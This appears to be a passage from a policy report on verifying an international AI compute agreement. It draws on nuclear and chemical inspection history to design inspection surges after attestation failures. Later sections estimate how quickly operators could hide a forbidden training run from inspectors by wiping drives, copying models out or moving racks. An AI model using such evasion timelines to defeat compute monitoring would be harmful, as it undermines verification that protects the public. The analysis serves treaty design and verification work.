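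Romania itself asked for a special inspection in 1992, a little over two years after the overthrow of its communist dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. The new government wanted to clear up what the old one had done. Inspectors learned that in 1985 a laboratory had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium, a tiny fraction of the several kilograms a bomb needs. The case was easy because the government that had hidden the work was no longer in power.

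In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two places that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. Waste from each round of separation would have helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work out how much plutonium North Korea had. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's head, demanded a special inspection of both places.

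North Korea replied that the sites were military and refused access. The Board backed Blix, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the Board found the country in breach and referred it to the Security Council, which called on North Korea in May to comply. China abstained, and the Council imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A deal with the United States the following year froze its plutonium production but put off the full accounting that the IAEA wanted, and the agency did not get the access it had demanded.

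The request still turned a technical discrepancy into a formal finding that most governments accepted, and it contributed to the pressure that led to the freeze. But it also nearly drove a country out of the treaty, which anyone considering another special inspection would have noticed.

The next obvious occasion to demand an inspection arose in Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, and seven months later the United States published intelligence that the building had been an almost finished nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused further visits and denied access to three other places that might have been connected with the reactor.

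Several former officials and analysts publicly urged the IAEA to demand a special inspection. In 2010 there was also a broader wish to use special inspections more often, which would have made each request look less exceptional. That August Glyn Davies, the US ambassador to the agency, said some countries were asking whether it was time to demand one in Syria. The agency did not demand one, and no special inspection took place anywhere else for at least the next ten years.

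Instead, the IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. The Board found Syria in breach in June by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions, and referred it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. The agency had referred the case to the Council, as it had with North Korea, without asking for an inspection that Syria would almost certainly have refused. This may be the best argument for not having asked. On the other hand, four years had passed since the bombing, and Syria had never had to reject a formal demand.

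### The gentler tool that inspectors use all the time

Inspectors make far more use of complementary access, which lets them visit additional places at short notice. This right comes from the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997 after learning how much Iraq had hidden from its routine inspections. Most countries have now accepted the protocol. Inspectors can use complementary access to inspect a building elsewhere on a nuclear site, visit a uranium mine, or settle a question about what a country has declared.

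The IAEA used complementary access 140 times between July 2021 and June 2022. That is almost 5% of the about 3,000 verification activities it carries out each year. By contrast, the two known special inspection cases are more than 30 years old.

Complementary access is easier to use. Inspectors can visit many of the places it covers even when they have no doubts about them, so outsiders can't tell from a visit whether the agency is worried. The agency's staff decide when to go, and no government has to put its name to a request. Visits are also frequent, so each one is unremarkable, and a country that receives one has usually had others before.

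The 140 visits show that countries will regularly tolerate short-notice visits if they have agreed to them beforehand and the visits do not single anyone out. They do not show that complementary access would have worked in North Korea or in Syria after 2007. Neither country had the protocol in force, and those that accept it are mostly countries that expect to have little trouble with it.

### Why requests are so rare

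Perhaps nobody has needed the right to demand an inspection because it has deterred violations, as the convention's negotiators hoped. Some governments do take the right seriously. Stricker reports that Israel has not ratified the convention partly because it could then face a challenge inspection at its secret nuclear facilities. But the right did not deter Assad, who kept undeclared weapons and used them. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had still not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country. Many of these states probably have little to inspect, but the omission suggests that they don't expect a team soon.

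The risks of accusing another state explain more. A government that requests an inspection may damage its relations with the accused state and may receive a request in return. Stricker names retaliation and the risk of refusal as the main reasons why nobody has used the right. Tucker likewise expected concern about retaliation to influence when and where a state made the first request. But retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because the IAEA has also hardly used its own right, and it has no military bases or chemical plants that a state could demand to inspect in return.

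The agency may face just as much risk, though of a different kind. It depends on the same states for access to hundreds of other facilities, and on its Board for money and support. The agency could lose cooperation at many sites because of a dispute over one, as North Korea showed when it threatened to leave the treaty.

A shortage of usable evidence probably matters too. Under the convention, a state needs only a concern to request an inspection and does not have to reveal its sources. But participants in Tucker's workshop expected that anything a government told the Executive Council would probably leak, and that inspectors would need fairly precise information to find anything. A government with an informant inside a chemical plant might have to either endanger the informant or make a request too vague for inspectors to find anything. The North Korean case fits this explanation, because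 the IAEA had its own samples and photographs that it could show to the Board, and it made a request. Syria in 2018 fits badly, because the three governments described their evidence publicly and were confident enough in it to attack.

Powerful allies can protect a state from the consequences of an inspection much more easily than from the inspection itself. Russia ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism with its veto in the Security Council, but it could not have vetoed a challenge inspection, which takes 31 votes on the OPCW's Executive Council to stop. A government may still decide that a request isn't worth making if the Security Council will ignore the result. This seems a plausible reason why governments didn't request a challenge inspection in Syria after about 2013. It explains much less about Iran in 2002 or Cuba's complaint. In Cuba's case, the United States could have vetoed any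 penalty against itself, but Cuba might have welcomed the publicity.

Another reason for not using the right is the fear that a failed inspection would discredit it. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought that one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the convention, and discussed whether a state should request one just to show that the procedure worked. By then, after five years without a request, it was already difficult to present a challenge inspection as normal. Bertha adds that the longer states wait, the higher expectations of the first inspection rise, so an unclear result would do more damage. If this is right, states now avoid requesting an inspection partly because none has been requested before.

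States also often use gentler tools. According to Trapp, the OPCW treated most early breaches as administrative shortcomings and offered help. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations due from members were missing. The OPCW avoided calling this non-compliance and ran campaigns to collect them. For more serious matters, states have invited OPCW experts to their own territory. The OPCW's 2025 update lists operations in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom that dealt with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals.

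These visits can identify a poison, but because they take place where the victims are, they cannot show what is in a laboratory in the country that made it. Members can also impose penalties without a challenge inspection. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that they restored them in July 2026. These gentler tools explain why states often did not need challenge inspections, but not why they requested none when they wanted to know what was inside a suspected factory.

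A shortage of money may make states more reluctant. Tucker noted in 2002 that the OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections and would have to cut routine ones to pay for them. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its share. Cost doesn't explain every case, though, since a government that could afford to fire 100 missiles at Syria could also have paid for an inspection.

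The absence of requests does not show which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict it. States would make no requests if deterrence were perfect, or if everyone considered the right useless. There have also been few known disputes. The cases above concerning Iran, the United States, Syria, Russia, Ukraine and Sudan make six, and none led to a request. If governments had a 39% chance of requesting an inspection in each dispute, the chance of six disputes without a request would be 0.61^6, or about 5%. The record therefore rules out the idea that states usually ask, but it is just about compatible with their asking in more than a third of disputes. Such a high rate is less likely because some of these disputes lasted for years and offered many opportunities to ask.

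It would help to know what governments said to each other in private. Officials who nearly requested an inspection could explain why they didn't, and their reasons matter for designing a new agreement. If they feared retaliation, the agreement would need inspections that already apply to both sides. If they would have had to reveal secret evidence, the parties would need a way to select sites without explaining why. Neither change would help if the problem is that the accused state would refuse.

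The cases best fit a combination of causes. Governments expected a hostile state to refuse or to clean up the site, doubted that the Security Council would punish it, and had easier ways to express their suspicion. The disputes that became public are not good evidence that deterrence worked, though it may have worked in other countries.

### Whether an AI agreement would have the same problem

A surge would avoid several of the obstacles to challenge inspections because it is a response to a broken device and involves no accusation. Nobody has to reveal an informant or persuade a council that a particular government is cheating. If the surge applies to both sides, fear of retaliation also matters less, because each will already have the other's inspectors in its data centres. In these respects, a surge is more like complementary access than a challenge inspection.

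The history of special inspections is a warning against relying too much on intensified inspection. On paper, the IAEA's right suits a technical failure well, since the agency may act when its information is inadequate, as it would be if its cameras and seals stopped working. Yet special inspections came to look like accusations, probably because the best-known one was a response to suspected cheating. Surges of inspections under an AI agreement could get the same reputation if the parties carried out the first one during a political crisis. The parties might avoid this by holding small practice surges while all the equipment is working, or small surges after minor faults, so that the procedure is familiar before a large one is needed.

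Someone still has to decide to start a surge of inspections. In October 2025 the OPCW's head reminded member states that only states, not the organisation's staff, can start an investigation, even when there are credible allegations of a chemical attack. If an AI agreement worked like this, one government would have to ask for the surge, and the other could portray a technical request as a hostile act. The parties could avoid much of this by agreeing beforehand which failures start a surge automatically.

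Once inspectors find something odd, a surge raises the same difficulty as a challenge inspection. Suppose a surge covers 190 data centres, and at one of them a team counts 600 fewer chips than the registry lists. The operator says the missing chips are away for repair. The inspectors want to come back, see the repair records and inspect a nearby warehouse that the host never declared. This request singles out one site and implies that the host may be lying, so the host has the same reasons to resist and the inspecting government has the same reasons to hesitate.

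Iran had routinely accepted complementary access for years, but it became a political dispute in 2020 when the IAEA sought access to two places that it suspected were connected with undeclared nuclear material. The agency made the request in January, and Iran refused, although it was applying the Additional Protocol at the time. The IAEA's Board called on Iran to cooperate in June, but inspectors didn't get in until August and September. They found uranium particles at both places.

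The result was still better than in North Korea. Inspectors got access after about eight months, and Iran would have found a permanent refusal harder to justify because it had accepted so many similar visits. The habit of letting inspectors in might help in the same way during a surge, but a surge meant to last four months would end before a delay that long did.

The parties could make it less obvious which declared site is under suspicion. If inspectors wanted to return to one data centre, they could announce return visits to that one and 19 others picked at random. At 40 inspector-days per visit, the 19 extra visits would take 760 inspector-days, a tenth of the effort in the original surge. A cheating host would probably guess the reason, but neither government would have to accuse the other publicly, and an innocent host would have less reason to take offence.

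This does not work for the undeclared warehouse, because there is no list of similar places to pick the other 19 from. To enter it, inspectors would need something much closer to a challenge inspection. The United States and China would probably find that harder to grant than any number of visits to declared data centres, because inspectors who could enter any building could also reach the computers of the two countries' intelligence services.

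## Agreeing in advance who can start a surge and how large it may be

Governments have tried before to agree how many inspections should make up for a weak technical check. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instrument readings did not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The two sides never agreed on the number of visits, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests.

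### What the seismic stations could not do

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They had data from only one underground nuclear test, but they knew that an explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, so every distant station should first record an upward movement. An earthquake should first cause a downward movement at some stations. They recommended about 170 monitoring posts on land, which they expected to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 such unexplained events a year and American experts about 100, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996).

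The scientists did not settle who would order an inspection. The Western side wanted one after every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case and every member to have a veto.

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests. The signals were only about 60% as strong as expected, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read. American seismologists concluded that what the experts had said about five-kiloton explosions applied instead to explosions of about 20 kilotons. At a meeting in Washington on 30 December, Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, saw three ways to respond: more inspections, a threshold below which tests would remain legal, or better instruments and more posts. The Office of the Historian's record of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, also describes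 an American draft rule under which inspectors would visit every unidentified event above five kilotons, however many there were, and 20% of the smaller ones. Weaker instruments would therefore automatically lead to more inspections.

When the Americans presented the new data in Geneva in January 1959, the Soviet delegation suspected them of looking for a way out of the talks. Herter acknowledged this suspicion in a letter attached to Smith's *Note From Smith to Gray*. The US government was divided between the Defense Department, which wanted to ban only underground tests above about 20 kilotons and lower the threshold as the instruments improved, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to begin by banning tests in the atmosphere. A panel of seismologists suggested improvements such as placing about 35 unmanned stations around each manned post, but warned in the Office of the Historian's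 *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* that the data still came from a small sample of tests.

A state that reports a flaw in the other side's attestation could face the same suspicion as the Americans did in 1959. Its claim would be easier to check, though, because engineers in the other country could buy the same server and try the attack themselves. In 1959, nobody could repeat a nuclear test without breaking the moratorium the three governments were observing.

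### From twenty inspections to none

In February 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a yearly limit on inspections. A draft reply for President Eisenhower, in Herter's *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower*, warned that once the United States accepted a limit, it would face pressure to go "lower and lower" until inspections no longer deterred anyone. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the British idea that spring. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1959), Eisenhower agreed to discuss it but asked what scientific basis the number would have, how the parties would vote and how inspectors would reach a site in time.

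Technical talks at the end of 1959 failed, and Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. The governments were close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, and the number of inspections was among the last open questions when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane on 1 May.

The table shows how the positions changed. Its sources are *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), and *Summary of Print Volume VII* (Office of the Historian).

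| Period | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Every suspicious event | Case by case, with a veto |
| Early 1960s | 12 to 20 a year | Usually 3 a year, then none from late 1961 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7; Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Settled for a ban without underground tests | None |

A misunderstanding made the last stage worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections, and wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to agree. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The two conversations in question had taken place without an interpreter.

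*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) calls the quotas of three and seven inspections a year political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The American figure started from a technical estimate that 20 inspections would cover 20% of about 100 unidentified events a year. But the disagreement about the number of events mattered more than the disagreement about the number of inspections. Three inspections would cover 15% of the 20 events a year that Soviet experts had estimated in 1958, while seven would cover only 7% of 100 events. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, so their chances of finding a violation were probably better than these percentages, but the two sides were still arguing about a quota without agreeing how many events it had to cover.

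They also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number and leave the procedures for later. Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to him in April 1963 that they could not fix the number until they knew how the inspections would work (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). Both positions were reasonable, because a host wants to know the maximum number of foreign inspectors it will have to admit, and seven inspections are worth little if the host can delay each one.

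The most promising compromise was a quota covering several years. In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy said he could accept this, or an annual quota from which a government could borrow inspections for later years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April 1963 newspaper report in Papers Past, put the Western offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

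In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, so a compromise on five might not have saved the full ban. He regarded inspectors as spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The American military also opposed a full ban. The two sides may have argued about the quota partly because it was more acceptable to discuss than their other objections.

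States carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. According to Burr and Montford, the 1959 data had exaggerated the problem. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Inspections might therefore have been needed for only a few years, and a surge is meant to fill roughly that kind of temporary gap.

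### One flaw report and five ways to start

Suppose that on 1 March a university team publishes a flaw that lets an operator forge attestations on one model of server. The team suspects that two older models have the same flaw but has not tested them. The manufacturer expects a repair to take four months. Country A has 140 large data centres, 80 of which use the model with the confirmed flaw, and country B has 60, ten of which use it.

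If either government can demand a surge, B could do so the same day. The process is most likely to stall inside B's government, where officials may have the same worries about accusation and retaliation that seem to have discouraged challenge inspections. If B has been using the flaw, it will keep quiet.

**A council votes to approve.** The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request. The two states in the dispute may not vote. If both sit on the council, 49 votes remain, and 20 members can prevent the inspection by abstaining. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has tested the rule.

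A request based on the flaw report would fail before the council voted on it. Under the test-ban treaty, a request has to concern a possible explosion and be based on data from the monitoring network or a state's own technical means. B has no data about a suspicious event, because it has only lost the ability to tell whether there was one. Even if the council approved the request, no state has to accept two inspections at the same time. Visiting 133 of A's 140 data centres one after another, at five working days each, would take about three years.

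The test-ban treaty has a separate rule for broken equipment. If a monitoring station fails, the head of the organisation can arrange temporary cover for up to a year, renewable for one more. This is the closest thing in the treaty to a surge, but it requires the council's approval and the agreement of the states directly affected, and it must fit within the existing budget. If a surge required the same agreement, A could refuse it without breaking any rule.

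**A council votes to block.** A request succeeds unless enough members oppose it, as with chemical challenge inspections. The test-ban treaty uses this method once inspectors are on site. They report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members vote to stop it. For the flaw report, A would have to find a majority against the surge, which is much harder than finding 20 abstentions. But somebody still has to make the request, and the council may accept a surge but disagree about its size. If members can only accept or reject the whole request, B has to guess how many visits they will accept.

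Neither kind of vote helps much when an agreement has only two parties. The host has a veto if both must approve a request, and any request succeeds if both must object to block it. The two governments could bring in other states or a neutral chair, but they would then depend on outsiders for a decision about their own security.

**A technical body decides.** Daley imagines a jointly governed secretariat that compares records of chip use with other evidence and asks for access when something looks wrong. Its engineers could buy the three server models, reproduce the attack and report which data centres have the flaw, so no government would have to accuse another. This might take a week for the model the university team tested, and longer for the older ones if the manufacturer was slow to help.

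The body could stall if half its engineers came from each country and they disagreed along national lines, as the seismologists did in 1959. The parties could reduce this risk by limiting the engineers to questions they can test. For example, the engineers might decide whether an operator can forge a statement on a given model, but not whether the forgery threatens the agreement. The parties could also agree that a surge would begin if the engineers missed a deadline.

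**A surge starts automatically.** The agreement might provide for a surge whenever a working attack affects more than 10% of declared chips and the repair will take over a month. If A's affected sites held a typical number of chips, the flaw would easily meet this condition. An automatic rule mostly removes the political decision to request a surge, but a technical body would still have to establish whether the condition holds. The manufacturer might promise a repair in 29 days, for example, or A might argue that the attack works only in a laboratory.

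### Automatic triggers and false alarms

In a June 2026 article for Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed automatic triggers for inspections. A global network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, plus any data that operators volunteered. Unusual patterns of computing would prompt an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. The researchers argue that this matters because states tend not to request an inspection when a great power protects the suspect. They leave open how sensitive the triggers should be.

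Their triggers respond to suspicious computing, whereas a surge responds to a broken check. An operator who used the reported flaw carefully might produce no anomaly at all, because forged attestations look normal. The power data might expose a forbidden training run, but the parties would be relying on it without the evidence they had previously compared it with. An agreement would therefore need a separate trigger for the failure of the check itself.

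Anomalies are also common and hard to interpret. A mismatch between a site's power use and its declared work could come from cheating, a faulty meter, a software update or a cooling problem. Suppose software checks 200 sites every day, or 73,000 checks a year. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, there will be 73 a year, or one every five days. If each started a month-long surge, new surges would begin before earlier ones had finished, and inspection would stay at surge level all year. If real cheating occurred once in ten years and the software caught it 80% of the time, only about one alarm in 900 would be real.

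The parties could require two independent signals before a surge starts. If each gave a false alarm once in a thousand checks, both would do so on the same day at the same site about once in 14 years. But requiring both would miss more violations. If each signal detected 80% of violations, both together would detect 64%. The signals may also not be fully independent, since a power cut or a new type of chip could disturb both at once. A state that wanted to weaken the system could also cause harmless faults on purpose until everyone was tired of responding to them.

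A better approach may be to scale the response to the alarm. An anomaly at one site would first lead to a question. The test-ban treaty, for example, gives a state 48 hours to answer another state's request for clarification (CTBTO, 2022). If the answer was unsatisfactory, a team would visit that site. Only a confirmed failure of a whole layer would start a surge, so a faulty meter in one building would not lead to inspections of 190 buildings.

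Even a trigger limited to confirmed failures could be too sensitive. Chipmakers disclose so many vulnerabilities that a trigger covering every serious flaw could send inspectors out constantly. The trigger would have to depend on what the flaw lets an operator do and whether another layer still provides the missing evidence.

### How many visits, and where

Parties that negotiate a quota before anything has failed will tend to choose a small one, because each visit looks like a burden and the host's security officials will ask for fewer. Even a quota that is large enough at first can become too small. If the number of sites doubles from 100 to 200, a quota of 95 visits gives only a 47.5% chance of reaching a single cheating site, down from 95%. A flaw may also affect far more equipment than expected, much as the American tests changed the estimates for earthquakes. After the failure it is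 too late to ask for more visits, because a cheating host has a strong reason to hold the other side to the original number.

An unlimited right to inspect would solve this problem for the inspecting side, but a host would probably refuse it. Every visit gives foreign specialists a chance to learn about the host's chips, staff and security. Without a maximum, the host's officials cannot estimate how much they will have to reveal, or find enough escorts. Khrushchev thought more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, and a surge could bring well over a hundred visits in a month.

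A formula with a ceiling seems more acceptable than either. The parties would agree on a detection probability and use it with the current list of sites to calculate the number of visits, up to a maximum such as one visit per site per month. Eisenhower wanted something close to this in 1959, when he wrote that the number should be in an "appropriate relationship to scientific facts and detection capabilities". The host would know in advance the most visits it could face, and the inspecting side would not have to reopen the treaty whenever someone built a data centre.

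The parties could combine this with Kennedy's idea of a multi-year quota, which suits a surge quite well because failures come irregularly. With 600 visits over five years, they could carry out three surges of 190 visits each and have 30 left. They would still have to add visits at the end of the period or after a third surge, so that the host never saw the quota run out.

The two sides in the test-ban talks also disagreed about where inspections could take place. Khrushchev wanted to limit them to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that an unexplained tremor outside those zones would be more suspicious than one inside them, though he accepted that such a tremor might occur near a secret military base. Data centres that do military or intelligence work pose a similar problem, because if the host can exempt them during a surge, it can put the forbidden run there. The parties could limit the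 number of exempt sites and their total computing power beforehand, so that the exempt chips would be too few for a large training run.

### Equal burdens

Every member of the test-ban treaty has the same right to verification and the same duty to accept it. This equality is hard to apply to a surge because A has 140 data centres and B has 60. If inspectors visited 57 sites in each country, they would have a 95% chance of reaching a single cheating site in B but only a 41% chance in A. Visiting 95% of the sites in each country would make the chances equal, but would take 133 visits in A and 57 in B.

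The parties could also limit the surge to sites that use the faulty server. Inspectors would then visit 76 of A's 80 affected sites and all ten of B's, a total of 86 visits instead of 190. But A would receive almost nine tenths of the visits because of a manufacturer's mistake, and might suspect that someone had known about the flaw and waited to use it to embarrass A. A few visits to unaffected sites in B would add little to the total and make it easier for A's government to defend the surge at home. They would also help if the flaw affected more server models.

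A fair rule would probably require the same detection probability in both countries and let the number of visits differ. Governments might find such a rule hard to explain to the public, who will notice the number of foreign inspectors more readily than the detection probability.

### Who pays, and when it ends

Members of the test-ban organisation share its costs on a scale based on contributions to the United Nations, and a member that owes two full years' payments normally loses its vote. Two states could use a simpler arrangement, in which each pays for its own inspectors and provides escorts and local transport for the other's. They should avoid charging the state whose equipment failed, because that would give it a reason to hide flaws. Charging the state that asked for the surge would discourage requests.

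If an inspector-day costs $1,500, a surge of 190 visits costs about $11 million, which is small by the industry's standards. A fund set up in advance would need to hold only enough for one surge, if the parties refilled it after each use.

An end date protects the host from a surge that becomes permanent. A test-ban inspection may last 60 days, and the council can extend it by up to 70 more. The inspection team can recommend stopping earlier, and its recommendation takes effect unless two thirds of the council object. A four-month repair would just fit within the 130-day maximum, but repairs often take longer than promised.

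If a surge ended only when attestation was repaired, a party with influence over the company making the repair could prolong the surge. American firms design many of the chips in question, so the Chinese government might fear that Washington would delay a fix to keep its inspectors in China. If the surge instead ended on a fixed date with no other condition, the host could wait for the inspectors to leave, even if attestation was still broken.

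The surge could last 60 days at first. The parties could then renew it for 30 days at a time, up to a firm limit of perhaps six months, as long as the technical body confirmed that the repair was unfinished. They would also have to decide what happens if attestation is still broken when the limit is reached. Operators might have to switch off the affected chips or divide them into small groups that could not train a large model. This would be expensive for both countries, so both would have a reason to finish the repair or agree on a replacement before the deadline.

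## How quickly inspectors can arrive and what is lost before they do

Once a surge has begun, inspectors still have to travel to the data centres and get inside. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, this can take five days after the host learns which site they want to see. An operator could stop a forbidden training run in minutes and erase the drives in an afternoon, so much of the evidence could be gone before inspectors enter.

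### From notice to entry

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the timetable for a challenge inspection. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before inspectors arrive at a point of entry, usually an airport. After that, these deadlines apply:

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 | The host has begun to record every vehicle that leaves the site |
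| 24 | The host has accepted the boundary that the requesting state drew around the site, or proposed another |
| 36 | Inspectors have reached the boundary and can watch the exits themselves |
| 108 | Inspectors have access inside |
| 192 | Inspectors have finished, unless the host agrees to more time |

Most of the wait is time for negotiating the boundary. A host that objects to the requested boundary can propose one that encloses it, and the two sides have up to 72 hours at the site to agree. The longest permitted wait before entry, including 12 hours of notice, is 120 hours. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours.

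Inspectors can enter declared facilities sooner. They must reach the boundary within 24 hours, and at most of these facilities the briefing and planning before entry may take no more than three hours. They could therefore be inside the facility 39 hours after the host received notice. In a surge, inspectors would mostly visit declared data centres, so 39 hours is probably the better guide. The five days would apply to an undeclared site, such as a warehouse.

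The rules for watching exits would need to change for AI. Inspectors may examine departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. That is reasonable for drums of chemicals, but a drive that holds a large AI model fits in a pocket. The rules also do not cover data that leaves through a cable.

Nuclear inspectors often give less warning. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the minimum notice for a routine inspection is 24 hours at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but the agency may carry out some routine inspections without notice. Complementary access usually requires 24 hours' notice. This can be as little as two hours if inspectors are already at the site for another inspection (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, 2021). An AI agreement could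 allow notice that short only if inspectors were already based at or near the data centres.

Under the missile treaties, inspectors named the site they would visit only after they landed. They gave 16 hours' notice of their arrival under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and 32 hours under New START. Once they named the site, the host had an hour to stop moving missiles and launchers there, and under the older treaty it had to bring the team to the site within nine hours. The host knew for a day or so that inspectors were coming, but it learned where only an hour before it had to stop moving launchers, which are hard to hide in that time.

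Inspectors arrive most slowly under the test-ban treaty, which gives them up to six days after a request to reach the country. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires points of entry from which they can reach any inspection area within 24 hours. The delay does relatively little harm, because an underground explosion can cause aftershocks and leak radioactive gas for weeks.

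### What an operator could remove in that time

Computing evidence varies much more in how long it lasts. Suppose an operator used 50,000 chips for a forbidden run, close to the number Shavit calculated for a very large month-long run. The times below are rough assumptions for an operator in a hurry.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. Copying it out of the building would take 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and less than three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Stopping the job takes a few minutes. Once the chips start other work, their memory no longer holds anything from the forbidden run.

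Erasing the storage takes only a little longer. A 30-terabyte drive that writes three gigabytes a second can overwrite itself in just under three hours, and all the drives can do this at once. If the drives encrypt their contents, the operator can delete the keys in seconds instead.

Hardware takes longer to change. If each chip has one cable that breaks the agreed limits, and a technician needs two minutes to remove a cable, 100 technicians would take about 17 hours to remove them all. If the chips themselves are undeclared, the operator has to move them. At 72 chips per rack, there are about 700 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. If the same 100 people worked in crews of four and each crew needed three hours per rack, the job would take three and a half days without a break. The racks would fill 70 lorries, with ten racks in each.

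| Evidence | Time to remove it | After two hours | After five days | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running job and working memory | Minutes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Model and logs on the site's drives | Seconds to three hours | Perhaps there | Gone | Gone |
| Forbidden cables | 17 hours | Mostly there | Gone | Gone |
| Undeclared racks | Three and a half days | There | Perhaps gone | Gone |
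| Fingerprints and network records already handed over | Out of the operator's reach | There | There | There |
| Foreign satellite images | Out of the operator's reach | There | There | There |

Inspectors who arrive within two hours could catch forbidden cables and undeclared racks. After 39 hours they would probably find only the racks, and after five days they would depend on evidence already held off site. Even arriving within two hours may not help with the most worrying violation, training a forbidden model on declared chips with permitted cabling, because the operator has no hardware to remove and only needs to start a different job.

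A hurried clean-up could itself be detected, because any of the 100 technicians could talk and a satellite might photograph the lorries. Inspectors would also ask why the logs were missing. But innocent operators routinely delete old logs to save space, so missing logs prove little unless the agreement required the operator to keep them.

Nuclear work leaves more physical evidence than computing does. Inspectors investigated four sites in Iran that may have been connected with a secret nuclear programme from 1989 to 2003, and found uranium particles at three of them, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023). Iran had let them into two of these three only in 2020, about 17 years after the programme ended. The IAEA decided that the fourth site was not worth visiting because somebody had cleared it thoroughly. A data centre has no equivalent of uranium dust, so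 after a wait that long, inspectors would have only the records that others had kept.

### The warning comes before the notice

All these times assume that the operator starts cleaning up when it receives notice of an inspection. In a surge, it would have had earlier warning, because every operator would know from the report of the flaw that inspectors were likely to come. Some operators could know even before the report. AMD's first firmware fix for the flaw that the ETH Zurich team found was dated 12 August, about three months before the press reported the attack. A capable government might have worked out what the fix was for by comparing the old and new firmware.

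Inspectors also cannot visit every site at once. In the one-month surge described earlier, 48 teams visit 190 sites in four rounds of a week each. They reach about half the sites at least two weeks after the first visits, including 46 that they reach after three weeks. Getting the first team into the country takes time too. Even with its long preparation, UNMOVIC still took 19 days to begin inspecting Iraq after the Security Council demanded access.

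The parties could shorten the wait by splitting up the teams at first. The surge has 384 inspectors, enough to send two to every site in the opening days. They could photograph the cabling, seal storerooms and take digital fingerprints of the logs, then form full teams for the longer inspections. Two people cannot guard a data centre day and night, and the longer inspections would start perhaps a week later. But evidence would have less time to disappear at the sites near the end of the queue.

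The agreement could also adapt the missile treaties' freeze on movement by requiring operators to stop deleting logs and moving hardware within an hour of a confirmed failure. A cheating operator might ignore this requirement, but inspectors would then only have to show that records were missing, which is much easier than reconstructing their contents.

Nuclear inspectors can already collect evidence before the operator knows it will need to hide anything. At some fuel factories, the operator sends production data to a "mailbox" in near real time. Inspectors then arrive on random dates at short notice and compare the data with what they find, so the operator has to decide whether to lie before it knows whether anyone will check. Data centres could similarly submit fingerprints of their work every few minutes, though inspectors would still need equipment without the flaw to corroborate them.

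### What nuclear inspectors do when a seal or camera fails

Nuclear inspectors measure material once, then use seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved or altered it since, so they don't have to measure all of it again at every visit. Inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (Bean, Blair and Pickett) describes continuity of knowledge as a level of confidence that changes over time. Confidence is highest just after a measurement. It declines slowly until the next check and drops suddenly if a device fails. Once it is too low to support a conclusion, inspectors have to verify the material again in full.

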